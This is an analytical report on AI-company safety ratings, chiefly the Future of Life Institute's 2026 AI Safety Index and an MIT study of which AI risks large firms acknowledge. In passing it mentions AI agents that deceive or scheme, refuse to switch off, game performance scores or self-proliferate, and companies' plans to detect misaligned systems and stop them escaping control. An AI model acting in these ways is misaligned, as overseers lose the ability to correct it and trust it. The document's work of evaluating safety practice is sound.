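The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, interviews and news reports. They also sent each company a survey of about 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. They then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

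| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and by outsiders |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures, treats and governs risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy, internal monitoring, safety research, support for outside researchers |
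| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, public warnings, lobbying |

Seven outside reviewers graded the companies, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise and gave every company one letter per domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so a reviewer could treat one as decisive and ignore another. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall result.

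Reviewers graded whole domains, so the institute has no separate grade for public acknowledgement or for strategy. It does publish the evidence reviewers saw under each heading, which is often more informative than the letter grades.

### A plan and a public warning

Under the "Existential Safety Strategy" indicator, the Future of Life Institute says a company should be able to show that it can detect misaligned systems and reliably stop them from escaping human control. The company should also say what would make it halt development, how it would respond to serious warning signs, and how it would prevent its own staff from using a superintelligence to seize power. The evidence sheet has a separate column for a "quantitative safety plan", which means a numerical limit on the chance that control or alignment fails. The institute's staff found no such plan at any of the nine companies.

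The institute counts only a company's plans for itself as strategy and excludes documents that mainly make recommendations to governments. It therefore lists OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which includes proposals for containing rogue AI, as public communication. This rule is sensible because advice to a government commits the company to very little.

The other indicator, "Extreme-Risk Transparency and Engagement", measures how often, how specifically and how prominently leaders talk about catastrophic outcomes. The evidence includes essays, interviews, testimony and signed statements, but excludes technical papers, model reports and safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety therefore cannot offset what Sundar Pichai leaves out of his speeches.

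This comes close to measuring omission, but the institute defines catastrophe broadly enough to include "societal-scale disruption" as well as mass casualties and existential risk. The evidence for Anthropic includes Amodei's warning that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. A chief executive who often predicted mass unemployment could therefore receive some credit here without mentioning loss of control.

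The table summarises what the institute's staff found on both indicators, with the grades for the two domains that contain them.

| Company | What leaders say in public | Strategy | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the most consistent in warning of extreme risks | None explicit, but regular research and planning | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Discuss extreme risks sometimes; Altman has become more optimistic | None explicit, but regular research and planning | B- | D+ |
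| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders discuss them regularly; Google's do not | None explicit, but regular research and planning | B- | D |
| Meta | Historically muted, with more emphasis since 2025 | None, but starting to engage | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Leaders increasingly engage; company texts do not | None published; the company says it has an internal one | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely discuss them | None published | D | F |
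| xAI | Elon Musk warns of them; the company does not | None found | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Researchers and policy staff have begun to engage | None published | D- | F |
| Mistral | The chief executive dismisses them | None published | D- | F |

All nine companies scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety. That gap doesn't show how much credit they got for warning the public, because information sharing also covers matters such as publishing the instructions a company gives its chatbot. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing reflects that kind of openness as well as Amodei's essays.

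### The existential safety grades

On the institute's scale, a D for existential safety means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans. An F means no credible strategy, or conduct that makes a catastrophe more likely. The highest existential safety grade in the report's table is D+. The statement in the text that no company exceeds C- is therefore true, but it suggests that at least one company received a C-. OpenAI's overall grade is C+ in the text but C in the table.

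Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had "no explicit safety strategy". They placed these three above the rest, with grades as high as D+, because they had done more safety research and supported more outside researchers. Between 2023 and May 2026 the institute counted 46 relevant research publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. Meta had nine, Alibaba Cloud had four, and the other four companies had none. Reviewers did not grade on volume alone, since OpenAI published less than Google DeepMind but received a higher grade.

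Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement and "risking an irreversible loss of control". One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Reviewers mostly found little sign that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had engaged with the problem.

Reviewers also questioned the technical methods that the leading companies rely on. One objected to using interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Detection alone does not prevent harm, but if researchers find signs of deception in a model before it does any damage, a company that is willing to withdraw the model can still prevent harm. The companies' weaker promises to pause are therefore more important.

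A second objection, to alignment itself, is less convincing. The reviewer argued that the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably came from models that complied with their users too readily, so alignment was working "too well". But a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is acting against its developer's aims, so it is misaligned in the sense used here. The objection does apply to training models merely to please or obey their users, but it has little bearing on whether better alignment would stop a system from escaping control.

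In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D each for existential safety and failed the other five companies then in the index. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) explained that Anthropic's D meant the company lacked an adequate strategy to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each risen one step, Google DeepMind's grade had not changed, and Mistral had joined the index with an F.

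A one-step rise is weak evidence of progress. If three reviewers graded the domain, one of them moving from a D to a C would raise the average by a third of a point, enough to turn a D into a D+. The panel had also gained a member, Trager, since the previous edition. Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which one reviewer thought had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. A single grade cannot show both this criticism and the panel's judgment that Anthropic's framework was the most detailed of the nine.

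Another reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, welcomed chief executives' recent gestures towards a pause or slowdown in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, but said they were "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

### An owner who warns and a chief executive who disagrees

Elon Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone else who runs an AI company. He called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in 2023 he told US senators there was a chance "above zero" that it would kill everyone. In 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20%. During his lawsuit against Altman in 2026, he told jurors that AI "could kill us all". He has also predicted a loss of control, saying that in the long term AI will be in charge instead of people.

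On their own, these remarks would count as "named as serious" for both loss of control and existential risk. But the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's corporate communications share no information about extreme risks. The institute also found no existential safety strategy, no plan for monitoring models inside the company, no relevant research publications and no programme to support outside researchers. Reviewers pointed to a gap between what Musk says and what xAI says and does. Despite Musk's warnings, the company received an F for existential safety and a D for information sharing.

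xAI's safety frameworks are a partial exception to this silence, because they have named loss of control since February 2025. They don't count towards the indicator on public warnings, but they do count in the domain for safety frameworks, where xAI received a D. Reviewers objected that nothing in its framework connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. The evidence sheet cites the version from August 2025, although xAI had published another that December. The later version might not have changed the grade, since the reviewers' main complaint was about who has authority to act.

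xAI's case shows why an owner's statements are poor evidence about a company. Musk may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone, and his belief may have influenced xAI's framework. But a customer or official who wants to know what xAI would do about that risk would learn very little from his warnings.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". He thinks the biggest near-term risk is AI's influence on how people think and vote, and that some large companies exaggerate existential dangers to win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. In 2024 he told the investor Elad Gil that the debate about existential risk was ill defined and had little scientific evidence behind it. He has also compared the pursuit of AGI to a religion, saying that as an atheist he doesn't believe in it.

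Mensch's position belongs under "named but rejected or ranked below another risk" rather than under omission, because he states the concern and gives reasons for rejecting it. Yet Mistral finished last of the nine companies, with an F in five domains and a D- for information sharing, and the institute recorded his remarks as evidence against the company. A company that sincerely rejects the risk will score poorly on an indicator that rewards acknowledging it. If Mensch is right that the danger is imaginary, Mistral needs no strategy for it, and the institute has penalised it for a correct judgement.

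His argument about motives is weaker than his argument about evidence. Large companies might well profit from fear of AI, but the fear could still be justified, and many of the people who warn about extinction are academics with no AI company to protect. Mistral's low grades also don't depend mainly on his opinions. The company failed on risk assessment and current harms too, and even people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction can expect a developer to test its models before release.

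Mistral complained about its result in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It argued that the index penalises open models, which businesses can adapt and fit with their own safety controls, and that it is itself risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. Zuckerberg makes a similar case for Meta. The complaint has some basis, since one indicator covers whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard once they can download the model. But another indicator gives companies credit for open models because outside researchers can study them in depth, and the institute noted this in Mistral's favour.

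### The arithmetic of Anthropic's C+

Anthropic came first with an overall score of 2.66, which the institute reports as a C+. The institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4, a B 3 and an F 0, with 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. Anthropic's six domain grades convert as follows.

| Domain | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
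| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

The total is 15.3, and dividing by six gives 2.55. The published score is 0.11 higher.

The difference probably comes from how the institute turns scores into letters. A score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the institute published a C+. It seems to round down to a letter grade instead of choosing the nearest one. The other overall grades fit this rule, including xAI's 0.65, which is an F even though a D- is worth 0.7. If the institute also rounds domain scores down, each letter can be worth a fraction of a point less than the original score. For Anthropic, these differences would need to total about 0.66 across the six domains, which is well within what the rule allows. For all nine companies, the published score is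 higher than the average of the letters, as this explanation predicts.

Leaving out existential safety raises the average of Anthropic's letter grades from 2.55 to 2.80, because the other five total 14.0. Removing it from the published score gives between 2.85 and 2.93, depending on where in the D+ range the domain score fell. Either way, Anthropic would have a B-, so the domain that matters most for loss of control lowers its score by about a quarter of a point and its grade by one step.

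If reviewers had given Anthropic zero for existential safety, its overall score would have fallen to about 2.4, which is still a C+. The overall grade therefore cannot show whether a developer has a weak strategy for controlling superintelligence or none. Averaging lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, which is fair for school subjects but less suitable for safety, because good protection for whistleblowers would not help much if the company lost control of its AI.

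For readers who care about loss of control, the relevant grade is the domain grade rather than the overall one. The institute publishes both, but news reports tend to lead with the overall grade.

### Public evidence and private judgement

The institute concedes that it relies on public information, which companies control, and that it has to assume their reports are truthful. It often cannot tell a company with no plan from one that keeps its plan secret. Z.ai told the institute it has an internal strategy for existential risk, but reviewers could not read it and gave the company an F.

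This limitation affects the two indicators differently. Grading only published strategies may underrate a company's preparations, because a secret strategy might still protect people. But public evidence is the right kind for judging what companies tell the public, since a warning has to be public to reach them.

A company may also stay silent for reasons outside its control. The Future of Life Institute cites a news report that Beijing instructed DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. DeepSeek's low grade for information sharing fairly reflects what the public hears from the company but is poor evidence of what its leaders believe. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law and policy to help them judge Chinese companies fairly. The summary includes a government framework that calls for preventing losses of control that could threaten humanity's survival.

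The evidence sheets are also selective. They record that Google's leadership does not regularly discuss extreme risks, and they cite Pichai's 2025 interview with Lex Fridman for his enthusiasm about self-improving AI. They leave out his remark to Fridman that the underlying risk of AI destroying civilisation was pretty high. One remark would not show that Pichai regularly discusses extreme risks, but reviewers should have seen it.

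Some of the evidence is old or comes from people's previous jobs. OpenAI's sheet includes posts that Altman wrote in 2015, before the company existed, and Meta's quotes a paper that Alexandr Wang co-wrote before he became its chief AI officer. These show what the leaders once believed, which is no substitute for what they say now. Someone who read only *The Gentle Singularity* or Zuckerberg's 2025 letter would not have seen this evidence. Because the index measures a leader's whole public record, it cannot show whether a particular vision statement leaves out the risk.

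Reviewers received their evidence on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Zuckerberg's August essay and Amodei's calls to slow down. Yet the published report credits OpenAI with calling for institutions that could slow development "when needed", wording that matches the plan Altman and Pachocki published on 8 June. The institute may have added this while preparing the report, but readers cannot tell whether it influenced any of the grades.

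Outsiders can check the evidence more easily than the reviewers' judgment. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which lets reviewers be candid but hides how much they disagreed. A D+ could mean that every reviewer gave roughly a D+, or that some gave a C and others an F. Publishing the spread of grades without names would solve this.

Discretion also lets reviewers give little credit to a company that meets many easy indicators, such as answering the survey, but neglects the hard ones. With fixed weights, the company could raise its score this way. Under equal weights, the existential safety strategy would count for only 1/24 of the overall result and public warnings for 1/60, which would be oddly low for an index concerned with human survival.

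### An assessor with a cause

The Future of Life Institute takes a side in the debate over AI. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the institute recruited public figures to sign a statement opposing work that could lead to superintelligence. The institute's website also advertises a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Axios cautioned that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. For example, Krueger initiated the extinction statement of May 2023, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

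The clearest conflict is within the index's ten indicators for information sharing. One is whether a company has endorsed the institute's superintelligence statement, which calls for a ban on development until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute argues that endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. But a developer could tell the public everything it knew about loss of control and still refuse to sign because it thought a ban unworkable. That policy disagreement would then lower its information-sharing rating.

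If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, a company that went from an F to an A on endorsement alone by signing a statement would add 0.4 to its information sharing score and about 0.07 to its overall score. That would raise Anthropic from 2.66 to 2.73, and from a C+ to a B-. By the same arithmetic, Anthropic would keep its current C+ even if it lost all credit for existential safety.

There is little sign that endorsement influenced the results. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, is the only leader of the nine companies who signed, yet Z.ai received a D for information sharing and an F for existential safety. Anthropic received a B+ although nobody in its leadership signed. The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) notes that Musk supported the institute in its early years, yet his company, xAI, now has a failing grade.

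The institute's main defence is that it collects the evidence but leaves the grading to outside experts, whom it says it chose for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. The reviewers grade against fixed descriptions of good and bad practice, so companies do not compete for a limited number of high marks. The institute also publishes its evidence with links and invites corrections. These measures are a good answer to the charge that the institute could dictate the results, but a weaker one to the charge that it chose the questions and the panel.

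How much this bias matters depends on the finding. The finding that companies have published no numerical limit on the risk of losing control is factual, and a company could refute it by producing the document. Giving an F for this is a judgement that depends on how serious the reviewer thinks the danger is. Someone who shared Mensch's views might leave the domain out.

Russell's standard is especially demanding. He asked companies to prove that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with what regulators require of nuclear reactors (quoted in Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). He said companies admit that the risk could be one in ten, or even one in three. A one-in-ten risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1% a year, a million times his limit. Nobody yet knows how to measure such a small probability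 for AI, so a company could make its models much safer and still be unable to prove that it met his standard. His comparison is more persuasive as a criticism of going ahead without the measurement than as a way to grade companies.

Companies have not seriously contested the central finding. When The Star reported on the December edition, OpenAI pointed to its safety research and testing, and Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities". xAI sent an apparently automated reply, "Legacy media lies". None of them named a strategy the reviewers had overlooked.

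The index may already have some influence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was affecting discussions inside companies, though he has an interest in saying so. Kulp reported that in December Meta was the only one of the five American companies that had not answered the survey. Meta answered in 2026, but xAI stopped participating.

### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

Two other projects rate AI developers on similar subjects. SaferAI, a research non-profit, assesses companies' published safety frameworks as risk management. It checks whether a company has identified its risks, set measurable thresholds, planned suitable safeguards and assigned clear responsibility. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. Its narrower scope makes companies easier to compare, but a company could score well even if its chief executive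 never mentioned loss of control in public.

AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, looks at what leading developers do to prevent catastrophic risks. Its last update was in September 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and Meta added loss of control to its framework, so it is more useful as a historical record than as a guide to current practice.

The three assessments are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. It also built its count of research publications by extending Stein-Perlman's list, which covered work up to July 2025. A criticism of a company that appears in all three assessments may therefore have originated in one of them.

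## The MIT study of risks that large companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri and colleagues, October 2026) covers 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including Nestlé and Hermès as well as Alphabet and Meta, whereas the *AI Safety Index* covers nine developers of advanced AI. The study records which of 24 AI risks each company had publicly acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 13 build general-purpose AI. Eleven of those acknowledged that AI can discriminate, and two acknowledged that it can be misaligned.

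The MIT study is good numerical evidence that large developers mention some risks far more readily than others. It is weaker evidence about loss of control and existential risk, because none of its 24 categories has either name. The researchers also counted statements from any of a company's documents, so the study cannot show what a chief executive left out of a particular letter.

### How the researchers reached a yes or no

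Saeri and colleagues ranked companies by market value on 15 December 2025. They selected the top 100 and another 100 at random from ranks 101 to 1,000. In January and February 2026 they searched each company's website, collected its latest annual report and had AI agents look for documents the search had missed. A language model sorted 13,999 search results by relevance, and a person made the final choice.

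The researchers ended up with 539 documents. Annual reports made up 41% of these, and most of the others were sustainability reports, statements of AI principles and company policies. The researchers excluded model cards, as well as interviews and speeches that a company had not published as its official position. Sundar Pichai's podcast remark about the risk to civilisation therefore could not count as an acknowledgement by Alphabet.

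Keyword searches found 7,085 passages, which the language model GPT-5.2 checked against the 24 risks. On a test set of 500 passages, the model agreed with human coders (Cohen's kappa of 0.64 to 0.88) rather more closely than the coders agreed with one another. A human reviewer then weighed all the evidence for each company and each risk, making 4,800 decisions. The published agreement figures cover only the passages, so they don't show how often a second reviewer would have reached the same final decisions.

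In June the researchers sent their list of documents to 173 companies and invited corrections. Sixteen replied. A text published after February was unlikely to be included unless the company sent it in.

The study counted a company as acknowledging a risk if a single passage in any document mentioned it. A company that mentions misalignment once in a technical annex therefore counts the same as one whose chief executive opens the annual letter with it.

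### Where the 38% comes from

Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 38% of the largest 1,000 did so. They examined every company in the top 100 but only 100 of the 900 in ranks 101 to 1,000, so they gave each company in the second group nine times the weight.

The researchers do not state how many companies in the second group acknowledged a risk, but only 35 fits their estimate:

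(68 × 1 + 35 × 9) ÷ 1,000 = (68 + 315) ÷ 1,000 = 38.3%

With 34 companies the result would be 37.4%, and with 36 it would be 39.2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 46%. All of that uncertainty comes from the second group, because the first group involved no sampling. The interval corresponds to about 26 to 44 of every 100 companies in the lower ranks acknowledging risks.

The weighting gives single companies in the second group a lot of influence. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged "competitive dynamics", the risk that a race to build AI leads developers to release unsafe systems. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 0.9% because one company in the second group did, and it is counted nine times. That company, the publisher and software firm Wolters Kluwer, warned customers that some other vendors "may be tempted to cut corners or skip steps" to stay competitive.

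The study's headline finding is that the other 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk. This has little bearing on whether AI developers leave out loss of control. Only 15 of the 200 companies build general-purpose AI, and nobody would expect a steelmaker or a shipping line to discuss misalignment. Among the 100 largest, the group that includes mining, construction and most manufacturing acknowledged an average of 0.6 risks per company, while the general-purpose developers acknowledged 8.1.

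### The 13 developers

The researchers classify 13 of the top 100 companies as general-purpose developers: Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, AMD, Apple, China Mobile, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, Samsung and Tencent. The table shows these developers' acknowledgements alongside the judgements of 272 experts, whom the same team surveyed separately.

| Risk category | Experts' estimate of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 | Developers' responsibility, out of 5 | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies | Acknowledged by the 13 developers |
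|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 39.4% | 4.6 | 41 | 11 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 50.0% | 4.8 | 35 | 8 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 53.9% | 4.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Loss of human agency | 36.4% | 4.4 | 4 | 2 |
| Misalignment | 39.3% | 4.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Competitive dynamics | 53.4% | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Power centralisation | 49.6% | 4.2 | 0 | 0 |

The two companies that acknowledged misalignment are Alphabet and IBM. For Alphabet, Saeri and colleagues quote the May 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which noted that protection against misaligned AI "may require additional Framework components". Google DeepMind had published two fuller versions by the time the researchers began collecting documents. The study is right that Alphabet acknowledged misalignment, but the quoted passage greatly understates what the company had written about it.

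IBM's guide to AI agents is more explicit, warning that an agent may use deceptive tactics to reach a goal and may become capable of scheming. It also lists the use of agents for purposes they were not built for, which is the user's failing and unrelated to the agent's aims.

Microsoft is one of the 11 developers not counted as acknowledging misalignment, which is surprising given Mustafa Suleyman's November 2025 essay on containing and aligning superintelligence. Perhaps the search missed the essay or the reviewers did not treat it as an official position. Counting it would raise the total to three of 13, or 23%. With so few companies, one doubtful decision changes the percentage by almost eight points. But nine more companies would have to acknowledge misalignment for it to match discrimination, so the gap is real even if the published 15% is too low.

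The sample of listed companies also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. All three have published texts that would probably count, and adding them to the original 13 would give five of 16, or 31%. That addition is selective, because Mistral and DeepSeek are also missing and including them might lower the figure. The 15% describes very large listed companies, several of which mainly make chips, phones or business software, so it doesn't represent AI developers in general.

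Some of the study's results were probably out of date by the time it came out. In the study, no company acknowledged power centralisation, the concentration of wealth and power in whoever controls advanced AI. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay is about that danger and also discusses misaligned AI, in the course of arguing that everyone should have Meta's products. In a repeat of the study, Meta would very likely count as acknowledging both risks.

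### What the experts judged

The expert ratings come from a Delphi survey, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds run in late 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts estimated the probability of each level of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In the main scenario, governments and companies carry on as they are and add no safeguards against AI.

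The panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. It put the chance at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for power centralisation and about 17% for misalignment. The misalignment estimate fell to 9% if governments and companies adopted cost-effective safeguards.

The researchers then tested whether companies mention the risks that experts consider most severe. They ranked 23 risks by severity and by how many of the 100 largest companies acknowledged them. They left out AI welfare because experts had struggled to apply the scale to it. Spearman's rho measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. The two rankings had a rho of −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28.

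That interval includes zero, so the result does not show that companies avoid the most severe risks. They may have a weak tendency to mention them more, but the result makes a strong tendency to put the most severe risks first unlikely. The exact value depends heavily on three risks that no company in the top 100 acknowledged, all of which experts ranked in the upper half for severity. Recalculating from the published percentages without those three gives about +0.1, also close to zero.

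The comparison between misalignment and discrimination is more informative than the correlation. Experts gave the two almost the same chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm, 39.3% and 39.4%, and held general-purpose developers slightly more responsible for misalignment than for discrimination. Yet the developers acknowledged discrimination more than five times as often as misalignment. The experts' ratings of severity and responsibility therefore do not explain the difference.

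The "severe" level, however, begins at roughly 100 casualties or $100 million in losses, so a biased lending system could reach it without killing anyone. Adding severe and catastrophic harm together therefore hides how much of each risk is catastrophic.

Saeri and colleagues found no relationship between responsibility and acknowledgement either. This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because experts rated general-purpose developers' responsibility at least 4.0 out of 5 for every risk, which leaves little variation to explain differences in acknowledgement. Companies were, however, more likely to acknowledge a risk when their sector was more vulnerable to it, by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point scale. Even so, companies in sectors that experts rated extremely vulnerable to a risk failed to mention it 77% of the time.

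The survey describes its expert ratings as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies. Many participants study AI risk for a living and may be more worried than other specialists. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for both studies and reviewed their design, but the researchers say it had no influence on the results.

### What the categories can and cannot capture

The 24 categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 74 earlier lists of AI risks. Most of the categories describe how harm comes about. Extinction is an outcome that several of them could lead to, and loss of control can have several causes, so it is understandable that neither has its own category. As a result, anyone who wants to know how often companies mention these two risks has to rely on the closest available categories.

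- **Misalignment** covers AI acting against the goals of its designers or users. An agent that refuses to switch off would belong here, but so would a customer-service bot that games its performance score.
- **Dangerous capabilities** includes deception and self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident. Google DeepMind's entry is its 2024 threshold for self-copying models, which presents the danger as one that arises if someone misuses the model. Amazon's describes automated AI research speeding up the development of weapons.
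- **Loss of human agency** is the closest match for passive loss of control. One of the acknowledgements is Salesforce's warning that an AI might send emails a sales manager had not approved.
- **Weapons and cyberattacks** would include an engineered pandemic that killed everyone. It also includes PepsiCo's concern that hackers will use AI to write better malware.

Thirty-five of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the last category, weapons and cyberattacks, which experts rated among the most severe. This total is weak evidence of an exception to the pattern of silence. The printed examples from PepsiCo and T-Mobile are about ordinary hacking, so the total gives no reason to think that 35 companies have written about mass death.

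The experts' severity scale has a similar problem, because its top level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in other projects put the probability of a disaster killing 800 million people by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is more than 60 times the upper figure, mostly because it refers to a much less extreme outcome. A five-year horizon also excludes most of the period when people who worry about superintelligence expect the danger to arise.

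The study also found that companies were vague about their measures to reduce AI risk. They rarely linked these measures to particular risks, so the researchers gave up a planned analysis of which measures address which risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure and 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three must have reported a measure without acknowledging any risk.

The MIT study proposes that every large company report on a short common list of risks, with additions for its sector and its role in AI. General-purpose developers would presumably have to cover misalignment, since experts rated their responsibility for it at 4.9 out of 5. A company's silence on a risk would then be much easier to interpret, because the company would have been asked about it.

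### Annual reports in the United States

For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 annual reports (10-Ks) that over 7,000 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the years 2020 to 2024. The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors section rose from 4% to 43% over that period. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in their business description.

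The Maastricht team's 43% and MIT's 38% measure different things. That team counted any use of an AI term in the risk section, including a complaint about the cost of complying with AI laws, which would match none of MIT's 24 categories.

To find out what worried the companies, the team read 444 sentences from the 2024 filings of 50 companies: the ten largest US technology firms, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk. On average, a filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competition, five on risks to society and two on reputation. The team sorted the societal risks with the same MIT categories and found that no company disclosed dangerous capabilities as a risk. Their breakdown also has no entry for misalignment or loss of human agency, although the sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

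The two studies use similar words for nearly opposite concerns. In the annual reports, "competitive" risk means that a company might fall behind in AI, lose customers or have to spend huge sums to keep up. MIT's experts ranked "competitive dynamics" near the top of their risks, meaning the danger that companies afraid of falling behind will release unsafe systems. Investors therefore read a good deal in these filings about how falling behind could hurt a company, but nothing about how competition could make AI more dangerous.

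Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found that the largest technology companies tended to blame societal harms on other people's misuse of AI. Meta, for example, worried about losing control over its business partners, warning that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties".

Annual reports cover risks to investors, so their omission of extinction is weak evidence about what executives believe. But companies can mention extinction in investor filings, as Anthropic did in its 2026 prospectus.

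## Why the risk is left out, and whether that matters

The 13 large developers in the MIT study acknowledged discrimination far more often than misalignment, but a count of acknowledgements cannot explain why. Company leaders may doubt the danger or think a hopeful essay is the wrong place to discuss it. They may also be worried about customers, investors, lawsuits, competitors or the US government. An early draft with a deleted paragraph on extinction, and an email explaining the deletion, would show why a particular text left out the risk. The available evidence is less direct. It is mainly leaders' stated reasons, former employees' complaints, and companies' conduct in court and towards legislators, so most claims about motive are inferences.

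| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere disagreement | The leader gives the same reasons for years, in private as well as in public | The leader has called the risk serious elsewhere |
| Genre | The author covers the risk in other texts and skips other awkward subjects too | The text discusses other dangers at length |
| Customers and investors | Sales or investor-relations staff asked for a softer text | The company names the risk to buyers and shareholders |
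| Legal exposure | Lawyers advised the author to delete a passage | The company has published the same admission elsewhere |
| Competition | Internal plans link public warnings to slower releases | The company warns while its rivals stay quiet |
| US political climate | The wording changes soon after a change of government | The wording changed earlier, or never changed |

### Sincere disagreement

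Mistral fits this explanation best, since Arthur Mensch openly calls the danger exaggerated and gives his reasons. Meta fits it to some extent. Zuckerberg worries more about centralisation than about the risks others raise, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had taken a similar view in 2024. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Clegg said AI's existing problems deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of the more futuristic predictions. Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement either, so their position looks consistent. It also suits a company that wants billions of people to use its agents, though that doesn't show that its leaders are insincere.

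Disagreement does not fully explain Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter, because he could have said in a sentence that he disagreed, as he did a year later. It is a poor explanation for Sam Altman, who signed the extinction statement, and for Sundar Pichai, who told Lex Fridman that the underlying risk was pretty high. Altman may have changed his mind, but neither *The Gentle Singularity* nor *Our principles* retracts his earlier warnings. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, became more concerned about the risk. In 2016 he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?", but by 2023 he was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use.

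### The genre of a hopeful essay

Dario Amodei justified setting risks aside in *Machines of Loving Grace* by the kind of essay he was writing. The explanation is convincing in his case because he told readers what he was leaving out and later wrote a longer essay about those risks.

A word's absence from a vision statement is weak evidence of what the writer believes, because these statements also leave out things the writer obviously knows. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's 2026 essay and none of "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram", although Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter.

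Genre largely explains the omission in *The Gentle Singularity* and the July 2025 letter. It explains less when an author compares dangers. Pichai told governments in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out, and having ranked risks, he can hardly claim that risk was off the subject. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay has whole sections on danger, so genre does not explain why he left out the Muse Spark breach.

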